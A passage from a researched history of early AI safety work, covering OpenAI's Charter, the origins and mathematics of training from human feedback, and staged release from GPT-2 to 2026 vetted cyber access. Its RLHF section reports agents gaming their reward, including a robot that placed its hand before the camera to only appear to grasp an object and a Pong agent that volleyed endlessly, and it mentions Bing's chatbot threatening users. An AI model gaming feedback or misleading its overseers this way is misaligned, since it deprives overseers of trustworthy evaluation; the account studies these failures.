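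Still, the core of the story is probably true. Musk's version contains the same unusual word, and colleagues would be unlikely to engrave a trophy about an exchange that never happened. The gift is also better evidence than Achiam's account of his own motives, because it dates from 2018, when nobody was preparing for this trial, and because Amodei now runs a competitor. The gift suggests that a junior researcher could publicly tell a founder his plan was reckless, and that senior people approved.

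It is weaker evidence that safety staff had power. Musk was leaving, so OpenAI gave up nothing by agreeing with Achiam. A better test would be a case where staff challenged a plan that the company itself wanted to carry out.

### The promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter, which the company published in April 2018, about two months after that meeting, also reflects worry about a race. In it, OpenAI described its mission as making sure that everyone benefits from AGI, which it defined as systems that act largely on their own and do better than people at most economically valuable work. It said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and committed itself to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt that research. OpenAI also expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and a year later, it held back its language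 model GPT-2.

OpenAI feared that competition in the final stage of AGI development would leave no time for precautions, so its charter included an unusual clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but it gave as a typical trigger a project that was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

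The clause addressed a situation in which two labs are each a few months from AGI and each is tempted to skip tests because the other might win. If the lab in second place joins the leader, the leader has time to run the tests. But the leader has to believe in advance that its rival will join, and the Charter gave it little reason to. It named no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough to AGI, was careful enough and had the right values. A lab is least likely to think well of the rival it most fears, as Musk's opinion of DeepMind had already shown. The clause would have worked best between labs that trusted each other, but those labs were also the least likely to race recklessly.

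It is unclear how much of this came from the safety team. The Charter has no named authors, and OpenAI described it as two years' work with feedback from many people inside and outside the company. It includes the concern about racing that the safety staff had put to Musk, but that does not prove they wrote it. The clause applied only to OpenAI, so it was one company's promise rather than a norm shared across labs.

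OpenAI kept citing the clause for years. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, lists the clause among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 the company published a new statement of principles without it. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote instead that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, pointed out that the promise to step aside was gone. A commitment to collaborate is much vaguer than a promise to stop competing, and the new text doesn't specify what would trigger it. But the old Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had not openly withdrawn the promise.

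### Did the safety staff speed up what they feared?

But OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that to be effective it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Some of the safety staff took this seriously. Amodei, who had given Achiam a trophy for warning against a race, became vice-president of research and helped to develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' introduction of him at an event.

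He was not the only one. Anthropic, which he later co-founded, has written that several of its future founders worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that a model improves predictably as it gets bigger and trains on more data. Partly because of those results, the same team led the effort to train GPT-3. The Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* mentions GPT-3 and *Concrete Problems* together as earlier work by members of one group.

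The objection is that people who feared powerful AI brought it closer. They built GPT-3, which led to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT set off the race that the Charter was supposed to prevent. They also published the scaling laws, which showed every competitor that spending money on larger models would pay off. On this view, a few safety papers and a promise that OpenAI later left out of its principles don't make up for the lost time.

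The researchers reply that safety work needs capable models. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep getting better with more computing power, and that something besides scaling was needed to give them good values. In the Anthropic conversation, one founder said that training from human feedback was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because smaller models weren't smart enough for it to work. Another said that the scaling research took place within the safety team because accurate forecasts of AI progress would make people take safety seriously. OpenAI later wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from its most capable models.

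This view has some merit. The 2016 paper is an example of what happens when researchers have to imagine the systems they are worried about, and one of its contributors now thinks it focused on the wrong problems, as Ord's argument about nearsightedness predicts. Outsiders could not count on studying a large model after another company built it, because the company might refuse to share it.

But the reply shows only that safety researchers need access to frontier models, not that they have to push the frontier forward themselves. DeepMind's team, for example, learned something about off switches from a grid of at most a hundred squares. "The whole reason" also looks like an exaggeration, since a colleague offered a second reason moments later and Amodei, speaking to Fortune, described his belief in scaling as a conviction in its own right. All these accounts come from people who now run a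 company that sells frontier models. OpenAI itself added a condition that critics could accept, that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, but there is no agreed way to measure that ratio.

Members and former members of OpenAI's safety team led the training of GPT-3, by their own account. There is fair evidence that safety was among their motives, though the testimony was given after the fact and comes from one close group of people.

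It is unclear how much sooner powerful models arrived because of Amodei's group. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind all the GPT models, in 2017. Alec Radford, who was not on the safety team, led the work on the first GPT, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, strongly believed in larger models. OpenAI would probably have kept scaling without Amodei's group, perhaps more slowly. Even Nick Joseph of Anthropic told 80,000 Hours only that the scaling-law research "somewhat led to GPT-3". On the other hand, most large companies did not commit fully to such models until ChatGPT showed that the public wanted them, which makes it harder to argue that someone else was about to do the same thing. The group could plausibly have sped up progress by anywhere from a few months to a few years.

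That number affects how much credit the researchers deserve for any norm. Suppose they brought a safety practice into use two years early, but also caused the models that made it necessary to arrive two years early. The practice would then have arrived at the same stage of the technology as it would have without them, and the world would have gained no extra time to prepare.

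## Did the safety teams invent training from human feedback?

Training from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the best-known method to come out of the early safety teams. They did not invent the idea of learning a reward from people's judgements, which other researchers had been testing since at least 2009. But they got it to work with modern neural networks, in a joint DeepMind and OpenAI paper published in June 2017, and then applied it to language models.

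Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown of OpenAI wrote the paper with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. In an interview the following month, Amodei described OpenAI's safety team as himself and Christiano, with a third person about to start (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*).

### Learning from pairs of clips

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula about sensor readings, which would be easy to get wrong. But most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, so the researchers let people judge behaviour instead of writing a formula for it.

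A person can't score everything an agent does, because the agent may need thousands of hours of practice. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment and learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
2. The software picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls it a tie, or answers that the two are impossible to compare.
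3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices made so far.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. Suppose these numbers add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. The predicted probability that a person will prefer the first clip is then

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the gap between the two sums matters, so clips worth 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win. The formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, dates from 1952.

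To fit the reward model, the researchers minimised a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(first preferred) + μ₂ log P(second preferred)]

The sum covers every comparison so far. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person chose the second, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are 0.5. In the example above, choosing the first clip adds about 0.31 to the loss and choosing the second adds about 1.31, so a surprising choice changes the reward model more than an expected one. Because people sometimes make mistakes, the researchers also assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the first clip's predicted probability from 0.73 to about 0.71.

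### An hour of somebody's time

Christiano and colleagues first tried the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons usually did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat a standard algorithm that had access to the score, because people gave the agent credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. In Q\*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

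Other tests had no ready-made reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but they thought the backflip it produced was much less elegant, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

The main finding was that human judgement was no longer too expensive for the method to be practical. People looked at less than 1% of what the agent did. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25.

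The experiments also exposed a weakness that the method still has. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines that helped people judge depth. Feedback that stopped too early caused a different failure. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reported that an agent playing Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth for ever rather than win or lose a point.

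### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted from the start to use the method on language models. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalled that Alec Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017, but that it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around that time, then built a larger team for the work.

That team published its first results in September 2019 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), whose co-authors included Christiano, Amodei and Irving. The team trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style. After the model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

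Summarising text was harder. Even after 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the original. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and a busy contractor can check it quickly. The contractors preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the contractors were not judging what the researchers had intended.

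Ziegler and colleagues also needed to stop the model from drifting into gibberish that the reward model happened to like. They subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model:

reward used = reward model's score − β log(new probability of the text / original probability)

A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The idea of keeping it close came from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who were not part of the OpenAI team. One night, while the researchers slept, a bug reversed the sign of both the score and the penalty. The model kept writing fluent English but was now trained toward the lowest possible ratings. The contractors had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text.

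Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. His team trained its contractors more carefully and collected nearly 65,000 comparisons of summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) found that people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The smaller model's advantage came partly from writing longer summaries. The researchers, again including Amodei, said they were motivated partly by long-term worries about AI, because they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

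OpenAI then applied the method to whatever its customers asked for. By then Christiano had left OpenAI, and Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind, led the alignment team with Ryan Lowe. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the resulting models, called InstructGPT. Its authors included Leike, Lowe, Christiano, John Schulman and Amanda Askell.

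About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked several answers to each of many other requests. A reward model learned from the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-3 to score well on it. People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT models made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text. They were no less biased, and they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked for it.

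In January 2022 InstructGPT became the default for OpenAI's paying customers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) called this the first time the company's alignment research had gone into its product. ChatGPT followed in November. OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT the same way as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. The acknowledgments list Schulman first and include Leike, Lowe and Long Ouyang.

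Labs in 2026 still train models on preferences, but a person no longer has to make every choice. In the experiments of *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), for example, a language model reads a conversation and picks the better of two replies according to a stated principle. *InstructionCP* (2024) mentions several methods that don't use a separate reward model, including direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons but keeps the Bradley–Terry formula. Where a computer can check the result, as with a proof or a program that has to pass tests, a lab can reward correct answers without collecting preferences.

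### What others had already done

The safety teams did not originate the idea of training from human feedback. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a system that learned a reward function from a human trainer's feedback. Riad Akrour and colleagues published work on learning from preferences in 2011, and Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues set out a formal framework for it in 2012. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged their predecessors in 2017, writing that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two of Akrour's papers.

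But the earlier systems were much smaller. Akrour's agents had at most four ways to move, and their rewards depended on features the researchers chose by hand. Some of the 2017 agents had dozens of ways to move, and others learned from the pixels of a video game. Akrour also asked people to compare whole runs, while Christiano and colleagues used short clips. This let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

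Somebody else might not have scaled the method up soon afterwards. Christiano remembers that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. His recollection makes his own project look more original, but it fits the record, because the published systems were all small and the 2017 paper reported costs that addressed that doubt.

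By 2019 several groups outside OpenAI were using human judgements as rewards for language tasks. Ziegler and colleagues cited work on translation from 2018 and on dialogue from 2019. They also cited Florian Böhm and colleagues, who published at about the same time and had learned a reward from people's ratings of summaries, then trained a model on it. All this work came after the 2017 paper, and some of the researchers may have borrowed from that paper. Even so, the dates suggest that OpenAI had at most a short lead in applying the method to language.

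Companies also had a strong commercial reason to want something like it. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on a web page, so a customer who gave it an instruction might get back a list of similar instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fixed much of this using less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed, and their customers got answers that people preferred to those of a model a hundred times larger.

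There were also ways to train models to follow instructions without human feedback. In 2021 two other groups built FLAN and T0 by training language models on large collections of existing academic tasks, rewritten as instructions. In January of that year, OpenAI had offered customers a version of InstructGPT trained only to imitate the contractors' examples. A company without a safety team could have stopped at imitation, at least for a while.

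A rival that trained its model only to imitate examples would have had a worse product. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the full InstructGPT to the version that only imitated examples 73% of the time. They preferred FLAN and T0 to that version less than a third of the time. OpenAI took the test requests from its customers and hired the judges, which favoured InstructGPT somewhat, but a rival would have cared about the same kind of customer.

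### Did it speed up the race?

Some people in the safety community think RLHF did more harm than good, for much the same reason that critics object to the work on GPT-3. It made AI systems more useful and therefore more profitable, and in their view it turned an awkward research tool into ChatGPT. Amodei had acknowledged a mild form of the problem in 2017, when he told Wiblin that his safety work might speed up AI progress "a little bit".

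Christiano answered the objection in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it mattered. He estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress during that period by a few tenths of a percent, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

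He also thought the work had done real good. Researchers could not study how RLHF fails until somebody had built it, and more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, use many of the same parts. Critics worried that RLHF would hide a model's problems by teaching it to avoid behaviour that looks bad. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of overseers being deceived. The robot that only appeared to grasp an object is a small example of this.

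One commenter on Christiano's post disagreed strongly about the downsides, and estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The commenter credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and pointed out that, apart from Anthropic, no lab focused on capabilities had built its own version. Christiano thought the success had more to do with a free and convenient chat window, a better underlying model, and a public that had not noticed how much AI had improved since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer, while the commenter thought eight to sixteen weeks.

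They also argued about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023. The commenter thought it showed what happens to a product without RLHF, while another reader blamed poor training data. Neither knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the case is weak evidence for either view.

OpenAI's own tests, in which people preferred the full version 73% of the time, cast doubt on Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well. But that figure doesn't show how much better people thought the full version was, so the difference in quality may have been modest. His point about ChatGPT's other advantages is better supported, since OpenAI had built it on a newer model than GPT-3. He also seems right, in his reply to the commenter, that safety researchers did more to speed up AI development by helping to train large language models than by working on RLHF.

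If, as Christiano argues, companies were bound to adopt RLHF when it became valuable, the safety teams deserve little blame for ChatGPT but also little credit for labs' use of the method today. They can still claim credit for making it available early. Christiano accepts this, and defends the work mainly as a way to start sooner on harder problems. He has a personal stake in this account, and he has since returned to OpenAI as a director (Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* covers the appointment). But playing down RLHF's importance also reduces the credit he can claim for inventing it.

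### How much sooner, and in what form?

The safety teams hastened training from human feedback, probably by one or two years. OpenAI needed about 28 months to get from its first language-model paper to a default product. If another company had started from the academic literature when GPT-3 went on sale in mid-2020 and taken as long, it would have finished in late 2022, nine months after OpenAI. If it had waited until late 2021 to see whether methods like FLAN were good enough, it would have finished in early 2024. These estimates are rough, because a company without the 2017 paper might have needed longer, and one with more money might have been quicker.

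The link from the safety teams to the product is unusually well documented. Christiano co-wrote all four papers from 2017 to 2022, Amodei co-wrote the first three, and Leike the first and last.

They also shaped the method, though it is harder to tell how lasting this was. The technical design has already changed, since direct preference optimisation dropped the separate reward model in 2023. The criteria for judging answers may matter more. OpenAI chose the contractors who judged them partly for their ability to spot sensitive requests, and it wanted answers to be honest and harmless as well as helpful. It also told the contractors to reward humility, which is probably one reason InstructGPT hedged so much.

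A purely commercial version could have learned from cheaper data on how users behave. Search engines had long used people's clicks to learn which results to rank first, and a chatbot company could have rewarded its model for whatever kept users talking. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a customer might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, even if those people would rather be doing something else.

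## Where did staged release come from?

OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May 2019 for its language model GPT-2. By then, computer security experts and biologists had been arguing for years about how to share knowledge that helps both attackers and defenders.

### Software flaws and bird flu

Someone who finds a software flaw can tell the software's maker first or publish it immediately, which warns users but also helps attackers. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, tells the maker and normally publishes the flaw after 45 days. It says that 45 days is already a tough deadline for a large organisation, and that silence doesn't keep a flaw secret because other people routinely find and publish it. Some specialists wanted no delay. Allan Paller, a security researcher quoted by Government Technology, objected that attackers don't need 45 days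 and that waiting "just plays into the hands of the bad guys".

Biologists faced a harder case in 2011, when two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether journals should publish the results. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The journals would consider leaving out those details only if flu researchers could get them some other way. Officials began designing a secure system for people with the right credentials, but they still didn't have one by March 2012. The board then reviewed revised papers and new evidence. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing one paper in full,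 and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for the other after further revision.

The bird flu plan depended on sharing the details with only some people, and nobody had found a way to do that. AI labs later had an advantage because they could let people use a model without giving them a copy.

### A report by some of the same people

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) discussed restricting AI research for security reasons a year before GPT-2. The paper drew on a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Miles Brundage was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and his 25 co-authors included Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Michael Page of OpenAI.

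They asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a finding, as security researchers do. They suggested a "central access" model, in which customers use a system on its owner's computers without seeing how it works. Companies already sold image recognition this way, so this would use an existing business model for security. They also suggested sharing AI research on hacking only among trusted organisations, which could use it to find flaws.

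Brundage and colleagues offered these as questions for study, not as recommendations. They also warned companies against citing misuse to justify secrecy when the real motive was competition.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but the company released only a much smaller version and withheld the training code and data. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. It called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a term from computer security. Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Clark, Brundage and Ilya Sutskever wrote it, so the people who built the model joined the safety and policy staff in arguing for holding it back.

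In its February announcement, OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. It did not promise to release the larger versions. In May it adopted staged release, which MIT Technology Review described as a revised stance. By November, OpenAI was calling this its "original" plan, but the February text suggests that the company first decided to withhold the model and worked out the stages later.

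| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A first report and a model contract for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

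Larger models wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI wanted to learn from each size before releasing the next. Four outside research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, and the universities of Oregon and Texas, studied the larger versions before their public release. Each group's agreement with OpenAI took a lot of negotiation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) suggested vetting partners once and then giving them several models on the same terms.

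### What OpenAI learned between stages

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether readers found GPT-2's news articles credible. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group did, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. For a second study, Kreps and McCain automated the selection and asked readers to rate credibility out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

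The last step added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more willing to take it. That was a reasonable way to judge one release, since the 774-million-parameter model was already public. It is risky as a general rule, because a lab could release a long series of models, each only slightly more convincing than the last, without ever deciding whether the total change was acceptable.

The results on detection were less reassuring. A simple detector could tell the smallest model's text from human writing 88% of the time, but the full model's only 74%. A better detector reached about 95%. OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people. At 99.9%, it would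 wrongly flag only 990.

Detection was also fairly easy to evade. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, a simple detector's accuracy fell to 76%. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist movements, including white supremacists and jihadists, and it produced propaganda consistent with each.

OpenAI also watched online forums for people planning misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found some people discussing it, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and there was no sign of anyone writing the necessary code. The researchers attributed the interest, which had declined by mid-May, to media coverage of GPT-2's launch. This is decent evidence about amateurs, but very little evidence about governments or skilled criminals, who don't plan in public. The researchers acknowledged this, and expected staged release to affect mainly attackers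 with low or moderate skill.

### Was it hype?

Many AI researchers disliked the decision. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, recalled that people saw it as strange marketing for a trinket, an insult to academic norms and to the "Open" in OpenAI's name, or the work of young people who didn't understand the world. The complaint about academic norms was partly fair, because outsiders could not fully check OpenAI's results or warnings without the model, data and training code. OpenAI also had some defenders outside the company. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that research could continue sustainably only if labs considered misuse before release.

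Other critics used arguments from computer security against OpenAI. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, set out the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), though he did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first said such models were not dangerous. When his team published one, he said they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to build defences. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version in August to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing what they find.

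Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that these arguments work better for software than for AI. A software maker can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. Publishing a flaw therefore helps defenders a great deal, but no update makes readers harder to fool. Shevlane and Dafoe also argued that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. That zone was probably small for GPT-2, since by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model five times as large.

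OpenAI's better defence was that it was setting a precedent. In February it had written that it was not sure the decision was right for GPT-2, but that AI researchers would eventually need norms for publication. By November others had released larger models, so the delay can't have been preventing much misuse, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give later developers a "test case" of a complete staged release.

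By the end of 2019, some labs had followed OpenAI's example and were staging their releases. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, a model that wrote fake news for research. Hugging Face and AI21, two AI companies, also limited what they released. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had planned to publish his own copy of GPT-2, decided against it after talking to other researchers. Others published full models, partly to oppose staged release.

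Clark's 2024 retrospective was more critical. He wrote that the misuse OpenAI predicted had happened, but mostly much later, with far better models, and so far with less effect than he had feared. He regretted that OpenAI had not run experiments to support each of its warnings. He suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led more people to copy it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Training such a model had cost about $50,000 in 2019, and he estimated that it cost about $250 by 2024, so no lab could have controlled the technology for long.

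Clark's criticism is more credible because he had signed the original announcement and had since co-founded Anthropic. The Brown students' example fits his suspicion about copies, though Grover's developers built their model to study machine-written propaganda. His cost figures are a strong reason not to expect any delay to last, but a short delay can still be useful if people have something to do with the time. In 2019 they could do little except study detectors and warn the public.

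### From smaller models to an interface

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and let approved customers send text and receive replies through an interface. This was the central access model from the 2018 report. OpenAI gave three reasons: sales would pay for its research, few people could afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by changing or cutting off access. It could not do that with GPT-2 because people had downloaded their own copies.

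OpenAI's commercial reason for withholding GPT-3 was probably enough by itself. The company set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Events in 2022 also suggest that money mattered more than concern about misuse. Meta offered researchers a model about as large as GPT-3 that May, and in July an international group let anyone download another. Withholding GPT-3 no longer kept that level of ability from attackers, but OpenAI kept selling access instead of publishing the model. With GPT-2, it had treated other groups' progress as a reason to release.

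Google also held back its chatbots. In January 2020 it announced one called Meena but offered no public demonstration, citing problems with safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in 2021 and let only small groups of outsiders try it the next year. Google's leaders told staff in December 2022 that a wrong answer could damage its reputation more than a start-up's. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay and apologised after internet trolls taught it to post offensive messages. Releasing a chatbot might also have drawn users away from Google's search engine, whose advertising earned most of the company's money.

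Google had safety researchers too, but its worries about its brand and main business were enough to explain its caution. A large company would probably have limited access to an unreliable chatbot even if nobody there had worried about the dangers of advanced AI. But such caution lasts only while waiting seems safer for the business than releasing.

Other developers preferred to publish their models. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the downloadable model later. The model leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and it leaked in about a week. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that every additional partner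 makes a leak more likely. Giving partners access through an interface avoids that risk because they never receive the model.

### ChatGPT and the end of waiting

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free. According to Mallaby, OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot, which Anthropic had built but not launched. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled." Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Google had kept LaMDA from the general public since 2021, but it announced a public chatbot within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

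Mallaby is right about the pace. Google had held back partly to protect its business, and after ChatGPT the same motive pushed it to release. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still kept their leading models on their own computers, where they could block requests and ban users, though they had largely stopped making the public wait while a small group tried the model first.

### Vetted access in 2026

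Staged release returned in 2026, when models became good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In February, OpenAI began a programme for defenders (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Its models refuse fewer requests from security workers who pass checks on their identity and purpose. Later that year, OpenAI said that approved users of GPT-5.5 could do authorised security work that its filters would block for others, but that it still restricted requests that could cause real harm.

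Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model when announced in April. Anthropic gave it to organisations that maintain essential software, including Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, to give their defenders what Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* calls a head start. Fortune (2026) reported that about 40 more organisations could use it to check their own systems and open-source code, and that Anthropic did not plan to make this version generally available.

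A week later OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that let vetted users do more. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It was shifting from limiting what its models could do to checking who was using them.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's version of a scaling policy. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development before releasing it broadly on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It reserved the most advanced security work for a small group of testers and planned to include more defenders later, according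 to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests involving attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitoring as further protection.

### Is this GPT-2's legacy?

The current programmes closely resemble the early proposals. The 2018 report suggested sharing hacking research among trusted organisations so that they could find flaws, which is roughly what Project Glasswing does. OpenAI's programme vets people once and applies the result to later models, as Solaiman and colleagues proposed. Amodei and Clark also link the two periods, since they worked on the 2018 report and the GPT-2 release before they co-founded Anthropic.

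But security practice explains the 2026 programmes at least as well. In 2008, Microsoft began giving selected security companies details of flaws in its products shortly before it released the fixes. Anyone used to such arrangements would think of showing a flaw-finding model to software makers first. The comparison with computer security also suits these models much better than it suited GPT-2, because defenders with early access can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. A lab that had never heard of GPT-2 would probably have done something similar.

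Commercial interest also explains part of the pattern. Vetted access lets a lab sell a dangerous ability to respectable customers instead of removing it, and many of Anthropic's partners are large companies that could buy a lot of AI. The labs also decide for themselves who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) had proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly because outside testers might hide bad results for fear of losing their access. Anthropic and OpenAI did not adopt that proposal for their 2026 programmes.

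Commercial interest does not easily explain why Anthropic held its best model back from general sale, even temporarily. Given who founded the company, the early researchers' influence is most plausible in this willingness to hold a model back at all. But fear of being blamed for a major attack could have had the same effect. And OpenAI, which had withheld GPT-2 over fake news and spam, chose to sell Astra to the general public with its most dangerous uses blocked.

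## Where did red-teaming of AI models come from?

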